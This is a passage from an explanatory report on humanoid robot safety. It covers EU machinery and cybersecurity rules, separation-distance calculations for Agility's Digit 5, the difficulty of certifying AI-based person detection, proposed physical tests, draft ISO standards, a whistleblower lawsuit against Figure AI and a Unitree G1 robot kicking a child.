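The rules are stricter for machines that keep learning. The maker must prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes itself during a learning phase. The machine must also be correctable "at all times" so that it remains safe. If machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, the maker cannot self-certify that function and must have an outside body assess it.

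The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A maker could argue that a neural network which finished learning before the robot left the factory no longer evolves, and so needs no outside assessment. That reading seems plausible if the network never changes, but much less so if the maker retrains it every month on data from customers' homes and sends the new version to its robots.

A safety controller sold as a separate product falls into a less strict category. Its maker may assess it without an outside body only if the controller follows official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

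Updates can also create new legal duties. If a person or company changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan, and the change creates a danger that calls for new protective measures, the law may treat them as the manufacturer and require them to assess the machine again. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt.

In January 2026, several industry groups asked for a postponement of the cybersecurity rules in CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that followed, did not postpone them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moved the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act. The European Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

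EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French occupational-safety body, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI concerned, and says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Both EUROGIP and a Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirm that the regulation will still apply from 20 January 2027. For about a year and a half, therefore, makers may have to submit safety functions that learn for outside assessment before the detailed AI requirements apply.

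### Security updates and frozen firmware

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires makers of connected products to deal with security flaws without delay, including by supplying security updates, normally for at least five years. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the rest of the makers' duties apply from 11 December 2027. A maker that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

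A robot sold before December 2027 is exempt from the update duty unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so the duty may never apply to the first household humanoids. The Commission's July 2026 guidance did not change the duties or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the guidance in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) for reducing the risk that routine security fixes bring heavy new paperwork.

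Parts of the Act limit the maker's power over robots it has already sold. Owners must be able to postpone automatic updates or turn them off. Where technically feasible, makers must supply security updates separately from new functions, so an owner could accept a security fix without also getting a faster arm. Products must protect their programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". The Act does not require automatic installation in factories, where it could interrupt work, but the maker must still offer the updates.

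A humanoid with entirely frozen firmware could hardly comply with the EU Cyber Resilience Act. It has cameras, radios and a large amount of software, so security flaws are practically certain to turn up within five years, and the maker could repair them only by replacing parts. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an online guide, notes that a serious flaw the maker cannot adequately fix may lead to withdrawal or recall.

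A small frozen part inside an updatable robot can probably comply with the Act, which requires products to be updatable "where applicable", based on a risk assessment. A maker may leave out a requirement that does not suit the nature of the product if it justifies this in writing and deals with the risk in another way. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, also says that makers need to meet only the product requirements relevant to their product's risks. A maker can easily justify leaving updates out of a current limit with no network connection, because an outsider cannot reach the limit and an update channel would create the risk it guards against.

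Makers must still deal with flaws once they appear, and the Act does not specify whether a replacement part always satisfies this duty. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, asked for clearer rules on products that makers cannot update remotely in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* (2025) are not binding, and no court has enforced the update duty because it does not yet apply.

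If a household humanoid counts as a domestic appliance and so falls outside the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act would still apply once its main duties take effect. The robot's maker would then clearly have to supply updates, but only the Act's general security rules would protect the frozen limits.

A designer can put the frozen chip on a small plug-in board. If a flaw appears, the maker can then post a new board to each owner instead of recalling whole robots. But someone could also sell boards with higher limits, so the robot should check the board's identity at start-up and not move if the check fails.

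## Keeping people at a distance: barriers and sensors

A designer who cannot make a robot gentle enough to touch people can leave it strong and keep people out of reach while it moves. Walls are the oldest way to do this. Sensors can replace the walls if they detect an approaching person early enough for the robot to stop.

### Digit's workcell at Schaeffler

A workcell is an area enclosed by barriers so that a robot can work apart from people. Carstens's *Welcome aboard Robo*, an article on Schaeffler's website, reports that Digit has loaded and unloaded an industrial washing machine in a workcell at the company's South Carolina plant since early 2025. Despite the barriers, a contractor for Agility stays nearby to watch the robot work, according to Futurism's *Call The Sitter*.

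A solid barrier protects people even if the robot's AI fails completely, because the barrier works without detecting anyone. The gate is its weak point. A walking robot needs a second or more to stop after someone opens the gate, so the gate has to be some distance from the robot or stay locked until the robot is still.

Barriers take up a lot of floor space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying a warehouse couldn't hold 150 robots if each needed a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, each cell covers 18.6 square metres and 150 of them cover about 2,800, not counting aisles. A robot in the middle of such a cell is still only 1.5 metres from the long walls, less than its own height, so the panels have to withstand a falling robot.

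A cell probably costs its owner more in lost work than in floor space. Digit can carry baskets from a press to a conveyor because both are inside the barrier, but it can't fetch a part from the next aisle or help at another machine when the washer is full. Sometimes the owner can bring the work to the robot. At a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, wheeled robots deliver plastic totes to Digit, which lifts them onto conveyors. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). But the wheeled robots do the travelling, so Digit hardly needs its legs.

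### The separation distance

To do without the barrier, the designer has to know how close a person may come before the robot must start to stop. ISO/TS 15066 calls this method speed and separation monitoring. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z

The person walks at speed v_p while the robot takes a time t_r to react and a time t_s to stop. The robot keeps moving at speed v_r until it reacts, then travels a distance d_s as it slows to a stop. C allows for a body part that reaches ahead of the point the sensor measures, such as an outstretched arm, and Z allows for errors in locating the person and the robot.

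ISO usually assumes that an adult walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot walks at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows evenly to a halt in 1.5 seconds. Suppose also that we allow for an arm's length and 15 cm of measurement error.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.5) | 2.72 m |
| Robot before it slows down | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
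| Robot while it slows down | ½ × 1.0 × 1.5 | 0.75 m |
| **Distance before allowances** | | **3.67 m** |
| Reach | | 0.85 m |
| Measurement error | | 0.15 m |
| **Full distance** | | **4.67 m** |

Nearly three quarters of the 3.67 metres comes from the person, who is walking faster than the robot and doesn't slow down. Every extra second the robot takes to stop therefore adds at least 1.6 metres. Someone running at 3 metres per second would raise the full distance to about 7 metres.

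A circle with a radius of 4.67 metres has an area of 69 square metres, nearly four times that of Diez's plexiglass cell, so people still can't work close to a moving robot when the walls are removed. Removing them saves space because the circle moves with the robot, and anyone may use the floor inside it once the robot has stopped or left.

The formula also treats a robot as harmless once it stands still, but a legged robot can fall on a person who has kept walking and is now only an arm's length away. The robot could avoid this by sitting down before the person reaches it, but that takes an estimated three to five seconds. Using four seconds in the formula instead of 1.5 increases the full distance to 8.7 metres, if the robot still stops walking in 1.5 seconds.

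Corners make the problem harder. If a rack hides everything more than two metres away, the allowances take up one metre, leaving one for stopping. With the same reaction time and rate of slowing, the robot may walk at only about 0.24 metres per second. It would have to move this slowly past the end of every aisle unless something else could detect a person on the other side.

### Digit 5

On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a humanoid robot built to share a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. The company calls this cooperative safety (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026).

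Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report. It can reach up to 2.2 metres and lift 50 pounds (22.7 kg), compared with about 35 pounds for its predecessor. It weighs about twice as much as the 65 kg Digit at Schaeffler, and a fall would release roughly twice as much energy, about 1,050 joules, if its centre of mass drops by the same fraction of its height. Agility has clearly not tried to make this robot weak or light, so its safety near people depends on detecting them and stopping in time.

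Several types of sensor, mostly vision-based, continuously monitor the area for people. An AI program running on IGX Thor, an industrial computer module from NVIDIA, interprets the sensor signals. A separate safety controller triggers graded responses when someone enters a danger zone. Lights and sounds warn people when the robot is about to move. These warnings help, but a worker who is wearing ear protection and looking the other way won't notice them.

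Agility says the robot can respond by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". The launch reports don't give the distance that triggers each response or how long each one takes.

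The robot loses the least time by avoiding the person, but this requires a free route and a person who doesn't change direction. Sitting down is safer than standing still, but takes so long that the robot has to begin while the person is far away. The robot could also stop at once and sit down only if the person keeps coming or stays nearby.

Tangermann writes that in Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. The company calls this posture seated, and 凤凰网 describes it as a squat. An assessor would care more about whether the robot can hold the posture without power, and what happens to a 50-pound box it is carrying on the way down.

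### What has a certificate and what is still a plan

Digit 5 is still in development. Agility expects to open early access in the first half of 2027 and start sales at the end of that year. Earlier dates have slipped. ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* (2025) reported that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, expected people and humanoids to work truly side by side in 2025. Shortly before the launch, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* still listed the first deliveries for December 2026.

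The evidence for its safety is at different stages:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Earlier Digit's safety controller | Functions at performance level d, according to Agility |
| Earlier Digit as a machine | Passed a field inspection in 2025 |
| Safety section of the IGX Thor | Suitable for functions up to SIL 3 |
| NVIDIA's safety operating system for robots | In early access |
| Digit 5's detection of people | Under inspection in June 2026, before outside certification |
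| Digit 5 at work without barriers | Planned for 2027 |
| ISO 25785-1, the standard for such robots | Being drafted |

Agility Robotics described the 2025 inspection as recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The inspected robot still worked behind barriers, so the inspection can't show that the new robot is safe without them.

SIL 3 allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The grade applies to a small section of the IGX Thor, which has its own power supply, clock and connections and is physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. NVIDIA calls this section SIL 3 "capable", meaning that a designer can use it to build a function of that grade. It can carry out a stop command very reliably, but it can't correct a neural network that has failed to detect someone.

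NVIDIA also runs the laboratory that is inspecting Digit's safety software, AI and cybersecurity. The laboratory is accredited, and NVIDIA names six certification companies that recognise its work. But NVIDIA sells the computer at the centre of the design, so the final certificate from an outside company will be stronger evidence. Agility also has a commercial interest in the result. It has about $300 million in orders, and 凤凰网 reports that these depend on the robot meeting its specifications and delivery dates.

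### Letting an AI detector carry a safety function

A laser scanner can stop a robot whenever any object comes too close, and engineers know how to certify one. But on a humanoid, it would also stop the robot in front of every shelf. Johnson explains in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the robot must first recognise that she is a human, "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. The robot uses AI to tell the difference, and if it mistakes a person for an object, it could walk into them.

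Agility Robotics says developers who use AI in safety functions should measure how well it performs, including how well the system detects its own failures, and keep checking it after the robot enters service. Neither Agility's account nor NVIDIA's includes a miss rate, the share of people the detector fails to detect.

If someone approaches a moving robot ten times an hour, and every missed approach counts as a dangerous failure, the detector may miss only one approach in ten million to meet even the weak end of performance level d. At that end, a safety function may fail dangerously once in a million hours, during which there would be ten million approaches.

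Testing that directly is nearly impossible. To be 95 per cent confident of such a rate, a tester would need about 30 million approaches without a miss, which would take three million hours at ten an hour. Agility's robots have worked for 65,000 hours, behind barriers. The requirement may be too strict, since many undetected approaches would end with the person walking round the robot. But confirming even a miss rate a thousand times higher would take 30,000 approaches without a miss.

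Using two different sensors makes the task easier. If a camera system and a laser system each miss one approach in 3,200, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same person about once in ten million approaches. A tester can confirm each rate with roughly 10,000 approaches. The hard part is showing that the mistakes are independent. Darkness affects a camera but not a laser, but a pallet may hide a crouching worker from both.

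Counting single camera images would also overstate a detector's reliability. A detector that recognises a person in 99 per cent of images, and checks ten images a second, can usually correct a miss almost immediately. But if an unusual posture or a reflective coat confuses it, it may miss that person in every image until the robot hits them. Testers should therefore count each whole approach as one trial, and include people who kneel, carry large boxes or come out from behind machines.

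A monitor can check for failures while the detector runs. NVIDIA describes one that looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data, for example because the lights have dimmed. When it finds a problem, the system stops relying on the AI and switches to a safer state. For a humanoid whose cameras have failed, that would mean stopping and sitting down. The monitor is much less help when the image is clear but the AI has mistaken a man in grey overalls for part of a grey machine.

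Monitoring robots in use is meant to catch the mistakes that remain. For example, the maker could compare the robot's log with recordings from a second source, such as wall cameras, and count the people the robot detected late or not at all. The second source is necessary because the log can't include people the robot never detected. Near misses are far more common than injuries, so they would reveal a problem sooner.

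Engineers are writing common rules for this in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions. NVIDIA leads the work and Agility contributes. In June 2026 NVIDIA still described the specification as upcoming, and its own material relied on an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It is normal for companies to help write the standards for their products, and few others know the technology as well. But this also gives them a say in what counts as enough evidence, so independent testers and users need to take part too.

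### Cameras on the walls

A warehouse can add sensors outside the robot. In October 2026 Agility announced a partnership with FORT Robotics that includes a stop pendant and systems that extend Digit's detection beyond its own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). A camera above the end of an aisle could detect someone behind the rack, so the robot would no longer have to creep past at 0.24 metres per second.

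NVIDIA illustrates its design for such a system with an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so the machine crawls or stops. Cameras in the building therefore check whether anyone is in the loading area. If no one is there, the system switches off the forklift's onboard protection until someone enters or the camera images deteriorate.

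TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the concept, and it solves a real problem. But switching off one layer of protection because another detects no one removes the benefit of having two. If the cameras miss a person, the forklift's own sensors no longer protect that person. NVIDIA's design also passes on only detections that meet a high confidence threshold and arrive on time. This prevents needless stops, but a doubtful or late warning is better than none for a person who has just walked in. Developers can change these rules and probably should for a humanoid.

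Wall cameras are safer if they can only add restrictions, never remove them. They could then stop a robot that hasn't detected someone, and if a camera failed, only the extra protection would be lost. The drawback is that the robot would still have to slow down at blind corners even when the cameras show nobody there.

### Wise's objection

In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, explained why humanoids can't simply copy the wheeled robots that already share warehouses with people. Those robots stay safe by avoiding everything, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful. She said this becomes very hard "if your safety principle is never touch anything".

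Her own answer was to separate collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time, from cooperative safety, where they can share a space but don't touch the same things. She said that no humanoid had achieved even cooperative safety, and listed seven problems to solve first. Detecting people was only one of them. Two others were controlling the load and making safe hands, and distance only partly helps with those because a box can fall off a shelf after the robot has let go.

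Johnson's point about the pillar resolves the objection for warehouse work, because a robot that can reliably distinguish people from totes can touch the totes and keep away from the people. It doesn't resolve the objection for tasks that require the robot to approach a person, such as handing someone a cup or helping an old man out of his chair.

For that kind of work, McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* recommends combining vision and distance sensing with touch sensing and limited force. The robot could move fast while people are far away, slow down as they approach, and keep every contact below the force limits once they are within reach. Household robots will probably have to work this way. But this approach still has all the difficulties of weak arms and soft covers, and limiting the force of a 129 kg robot's hands does not protect a person if the robot falls on them during a handover.

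### How much work the robot loses

A robot loses working time when it stops for people. Someone who walks straight across a circle with a radius of 4.67 metres is inside it for nearly six seconds. If the robot then takes about four more seconds to check that the area is clear and start moving again, it loses ten seconds each time someone passes. If it sits down and has to get up again, it might lose 20 seconds.

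| People passing per hour | Time lost if it stops | Time lost if it sits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 3% |
| 30 | 8% | 17% |
| 60 | 17% | 33% |
| 120 | 33% | 67% |

These figures assume that people pass one at a time. When several walk by together, the robot stops only once and loses less time. If a worker stands beside it to talk to a colleague, it loses much more.

The loss hardly matters in a quiet aisle and may be acceptable even in a busier one. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes, which Agility says allows more than 20 hours of work a day. The previous model ran for twice as long as it charged, so it could work for at most 16 hours a day. If Digit 5 loses 17 per cent of its 20 hours, it works for 16.6 hours, slightly longer than its predecessor could in a cell.

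Stops don't slow production if the robot would have been waiting anyway. Diez told eWeek that at Schaeffler, Digit can deliver parts faster than the washer can process them. If the washer took a load every 80 seconds and Digit needed 60, the robot could stand still for a quarter of its time without slowing production, as long as a small stock of parts covered the longer pauses.

The owner can also reduce stops by moving a footpath or scheduling the robot for the night shift. The owner needs to measure how often people pass before buying the robot. If people pass 120 times an hour and the robot sits down each time, a plexiglass wall would be the better investment.

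### Why the method suits warehouses better than homes

A warehouse has long aisles and trained adult workers, and the employer can decide where they walk. The owner can hang cameras from the ceiling, and the robot mostly handles boxes. Agility plans to move from warehouses to the back rooms of shops and hospitals, and only later to homes, where it says proving safety will take far more evidence.

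A kitchen of three by four metres measures five metres from corner to corner. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second and keeps a distance of 4.67 metres from people could hardly ever move while someone was in the room. At 0.25 metres per second, the distance falls to two metres. The robot could then wipe one end of the counter while a person sat at the far end of the table, but it would have to stop every time they got up for a glass of water.

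Warehouse experience may also help less in homes than Agility hopes. It can show that the computers are reliable and that the robot stops when it should. But it provides hardly any evidence about whether the detector recognises a baby crawling under a table or a child wrapped in a blanket, because the robot doesn't encounter either in a warehouse.

Distance could still protect a family if their robot worked only while everyone was out. The robot could carry the laundry upstairs and move the furniture to vacuum, then sit down when the front door opens. A switch on the door is cheap, needs no AI, and would usually give the robot more warning than its cameras could. The switch wouldn't detect someone already inside, so the family would have to make sure the house was empty before the robot started.

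## Testing the finished robot, and what a lawsuit and accidents have shown

An assessor has to test the finished robot with the software customers will receive, whether the maker relies on weak arms, a stop button or distance from people for safety. Approving the motors, cameras and safety controller separately is not enough, because the robot can still fall over after a certified controller sends the correct stop command.

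No published standard seems to contain a full test programme for humanoids. The hazards suggest five tests. The first uses a robot that works as intended, and the last uses one that has lost a part or a radio link.

### Contact force and pressure at the worst points

DGUV expects designers to minimize contact between people and the robot, so the assessor measures only the contacts that remain. The measuring device is a force sensor behind a spring as stiff as the body part it represents, with a pressure-sensitive film on top. The assessor bolts the device to a bench to imitate a hand trapped on a worktop, or mounts it on a sliding carriage with the effective mass of the body part to imitate someone who can recoil.

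Measuring every possible contact would take weeks, so the assessor looks for the worst ones. A hand carrying the heaviest load at full reach probably strikes hardest. The elbow presses harder than the hand because it is closer to the shoulder motor. The gap between the upper arm and the torso can trap a child's fingers when the arm comes down. The battery should be full, because its higher voltage lets the motors turn faster. The robot should also hold the sharpest object its maker allows.

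Friction and posture vary, so each measurement needs repeating. If the readings have a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the average force on a trapped hand has to stay below about 117 N for nearly all of them to stay under the 140 N limit. If even one reading exceeds the limit, the design should fail at that speed. The maker may slow the robot down and retest it, but should then advertise the robot's performance at the lower speed.

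### Stopping time and distance with a full load

The assessor gives the robot its maximum load, has it walk at top speed and triggers a stop. The assessor should use an outside camera to time the stop from the button press to the last movement, because the robot's own log may start only when its computer registers the command. The assessor repeats the test on carpet, on a wet floor and down the steepest permitted slope.

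When the robot is stopped matters as much as the floor it is on. A computer can trigger stops at random points in a step and in a task, including while the robot is picking something up. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one stop in a hundred goes wrong, the assessor needs about 300 stops without a failure. At two minutes per stop, the test takes about ten hours.

A robot that falls, drops its load or hits something while stopping should fail the test. A robot that stops slowly may still pass, because the owner can sometimes compensate by keeping people farther away. In the earlier calculation, a robot without barriers stops in 1.5 seconds and needs 4.67 metres between it and people. If the loaded robot takes 2.0 seconds, it needs 5.72 metres. The design fails if its sensors cannot detect a person that far away, or if the maker leaves 4.67 metres in the manual.

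### Falls from several postures

In the fall test, the assessor cuts the power while the robot is standing, in mid-step, reaching for a high shelf with a load, bending down, and rising from a chair. One crash-test dummy should stand within reach of the robot and another should sit on the floor. Car makers already use such dummies of adults and children.

Every full-size humanoid would fail under the limits for ordinary contact, so the assessor needs a different criterion for rare accidents. Car-safety engineers accept that a crash will hurt and try to prevent serious injury. Their injury indices are too lax for daily contact with a robot, but they seem right for a 129 kg machine landing on someone. If a robot falling on a child dummy exceeds the injury threshold for the head, the design should fail for use around children.

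How often the robot falls also matters. Suppose it falls once in 1,000 hours, someone is close enough to be hit a tenth of the time, and a quarter of the falls are toward that person. One robot would then hit a person about once in 40,000 hours. A fleet of 10,000 household robots, each working four hours a day, would reach 40,000 hours every day and so hit about one person a day. The maker would have to make falls far rarer, and would need thousands of hours of walking tests to prove it had.

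The assessor should also watch what the robot does after it lands. A robot that keeps thrashing on the floor should fail the test even if the fall was gentle.

### One fault at a time

In a fault-injection test, the assessor breaks one part of a safety function and checks whether the function still works. Designers who aim for performance level d usually duplicate the important parts, so that if one fails, the other can take over.

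| Fault | How the assessor creates it | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| A wire to the stop button breaks | Unplug it | Stop and refuse to restart |
| A power switch sticks closed | Bridge its contacts | Cut the power with the second switch |
| A joint sensor freezes | Repeat its last reading | Notice the mismatch with the motor and stop |
| The main computer misjudges the load | Report a full shopping bag in an empty hand | Stay below the wired current limit |
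| The safety controller freezes | Halt its program | Stop when the watchdog timer runs out |
| A camera goes blind | Cover the lens | Slow down or stop |

The robot must also detect the fault, which is easy to miss because everything still seems to work. Suppose a robot runs day and night, and each of its two power switches sticks closed on average once in 100,000 hours. If the robot never tests them, both will have stuck within five years in about one robot in eight, and the stop button will no longer cut the power. If it tests both switches every day and refuses to start when one has stuck, both will stick between two tests in only about one robot in 10,000 over the same period. A design should therefore fail the test if it stays safe after a fault but restarts the next morning without reporting it.

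### Loss of communication

In the last test, the assessor interrupts each link in turn, including the robot's internal network between the safety controller and the motors. The interruption should come at an awkward moment, such as when the robot is halfway up a step or supporting a dummy as it rises from a chair.

If the maker allows half a second to detect the loss of signal and one second to stop, a robot walking at one metre per second should come to rest within about a metre. A design should fail the test if the robot moves further, falls, or starts again by itself when the signal returns.

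A delayed link can be more dangerous than a lost one, because if the video freezes on an empty room, a remote operator may keep moving the robot's arm after a child has walked in. To guard against this, the robot can put a time stamp on every picture, and the operator's equipment can return the latest stamp with each command. The robot stops if that stamp is more than half a second old. The assessor can test this by freezing the picture while leaving the command link working.

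### Which standards exist and which are drafts

ISO is writing a standard for factory robots that fall over when they lose power, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1). It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, after ISO listed it as a working draft a year earlier. National standards bodies still had to comment and vote on a later draft, so a factory owner could not yet ask for a robot that complies with the finished standard.

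The proposal that started the work, ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, explains why the older standards are not enough. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial use.

The draft also has gaps. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will cover installing the robot for a particular job. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It therefore seems not to cover a factory humanoid steered by remote control, although such a robot can fall on a colleague just as hard as one that steers itself.

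The relevant standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. The edition in force in June 2026, published in 2014, says that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on pain and injury limits for collisions. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in the standard and called for a new one for robots in public places. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, acknowledges that the 2014 edition paid too little attention to the differences between types of robot, and that some requirements did not reflect the parts that manufacturers could buy.

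The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. It covers commercial as well as personal robots, including vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers, delivery robots and exoskeletons.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that a robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. The revision acknowledges such hazards but, according to Lee, sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them. This criticism concerns behaviour rather than contact force. For example, an old woman might step backwards as a robot approaches, trip over a rug and break her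 hip without the robot touching her.

Lee also asks whose way of walking sets the baseline, and says that older people are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. A separation distance based on an adult who walks at 1.6 metres per second does not account for someone with a walking frame who cannot stop or turn quickly.

ISO does not seem to have replied to Lee publicly. The closest it has come to an answer is its summary of the final draft, where it promises requirements based on the conditions of physical contact and more information on functional safety. ISO also has a working group on biomechanical data and methods of validating human-robot contact. This work may lead to better force limits, but it would not help the woman who tripped over the rug.

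The committee can reasonably argue that one limit on how people may react to a robot would hardly suit both vacuum cleaners and exoskeletons, and that a number without data would be arbitrary. But a standard can require a test before anyone knows the right limit. A maker could have its robot approach 50 people over the age of 75, each wearing a harness attached to the ceiling, and report how many stumbled at each speed and distance. Buyers could then compare robots, and ISO would have a basis for setting a limit in the next edition.

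China is preparing its own rules. In early 2026 a committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework of standards for humanoids, and one of its six parts covers safety and ethics. Such a framework groups present and future standards but does not itself set a force limit. The individual standards will matter outside China too, because the robot in the best-documented accidents, Unitree's G1, is Chinese.

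### Gruendel against Figure AI

The most detailed public claims about the force of a commercial humanoid come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure AI's head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would disprove his "falsehoods" in court.

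Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes Gruendel's complaint, which alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. In July 2025 he ran impact tests, mostly relevant to the Figure 02. He says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", which he estimated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

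The contact limits can be used to estimate the forces behind these two ratios. If Gruendel took the forehead limit of 130 N as his threshold of pain, the force was about 2,600 N and a skull would break at less than 1,300 N, which seems too low. If he took 280 N, the limit for a brief blow to the hand or chest, the force was about 5,600 N and a skull would break at less than 2,800 N. This is plausible for the thin bone at the side of the head, though probably not for the forehead.

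The result also depends on what the robot hit. By the spring formula, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg reaches 5,600 N at about 8.3 metres per second against a fixed target as stiff as a skull, but at 3.2 metres per second against a steel plate with a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm. The passages quoted in the press do not describe the target, so the claimed force could have come from an extremely fast arm or from a much slower one hitting a hard plate. The test records would show which target was used and how fast the arm was moving.

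In another alleged incident, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee who stood next to it. The punch left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. A refrigerator door is usually thin sheet metal over foam, and a sharp knuckle can damage it with much less force than a flat hand, so the gash alone doesn't prove that the robot was enormously strong. An engineer could estimate the force by reproducing the damage on an identical door.

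The allegations about the emergency stop are more relevant to the design. According to Gizmodo, Gruendel tried to have a stop button added to protect employees, and Figure cooperated at first, then more or less abandoned the effort. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a post on an independent robotics blog, reports that he also complained that the emergency stop's certification was removed or downgraded. It adds that employees allegedly stood close to the robots without the required barriers or training, and that one robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

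Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel also accuses Figure's chief engineer of removing a safety feature because he disliked its appearance, and of gutting a safety plan that investors had seen before they invested. If true, both accusations would be more worrying than the refrigerator incident, because faster motors and a careless approval process can end up in every robot.

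Gruendel says that his manager raised his salary by $10,000 a year shortly before he was dismissed, and that on 2 September 2025 the company told him the reason was a change in business direction. This account fits poorly with Figure's later explanation, but so far it comes only from his side. Figure's lawyers could point to his public post of June 2025, which praised the company's "safety-forward approach", but that post was about the battery, and he wrote it before the impact tests.

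A verdict may not establish whether the robot is dangerous. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's summary, explains that Gruendel relies on two California laws against punishing employees who raise safety concerns. One protects a person who reasonably believes the employer is breaking the law. The other presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint, though Figure may rebut that. Gruendel could therefore win even if his force estimate was too high. Even if the robot can crack a skull, Figure could win by showing that he did his job badly.

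DDG's summary dates from 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after the filing, and mentions no ruling, settlement or trial date. If the case goes to trial, the test data could become public. Figure could also publish the data now, along with the same measurements for the Figure 03, the padded robot it wants to sell to households.

### Accidents in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented accident happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China, and became public in early June 2026. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that a Unitree G1 was performing martial arts when a boy of kindergarten age leaned in close. The robot's foot hit him in the abdomen during a spinning kick. He crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. A video of the kick, which *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) calls a roundhouse kick,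 then spread online.

Accounts differ on who was in control. Lim describes such shows as programmed routines. The boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot and offered no help afterwards, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Both accounts can be true if staff started each programmed move by remote control. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, nothing had broken, and repairing the robot would not prevent another accident.

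Lim gives the force of the G1's kick as about 100 N, which is probably far too low for a spinning kick. The ISO limit for a brief blow to an adult's abdomen is 220 N, so a 100 N kick would be acceptable in a factory. If the foot has an effective mass of 2 kg, the boy weighs 18 kg and his abdomen is as soft as an adult's (10 N/mm), the collision formula gives a force of 100 N when the foot moves at 0.75 metres per second, slower than a stroll. At 3 metres per second, the force would be about 400 N.

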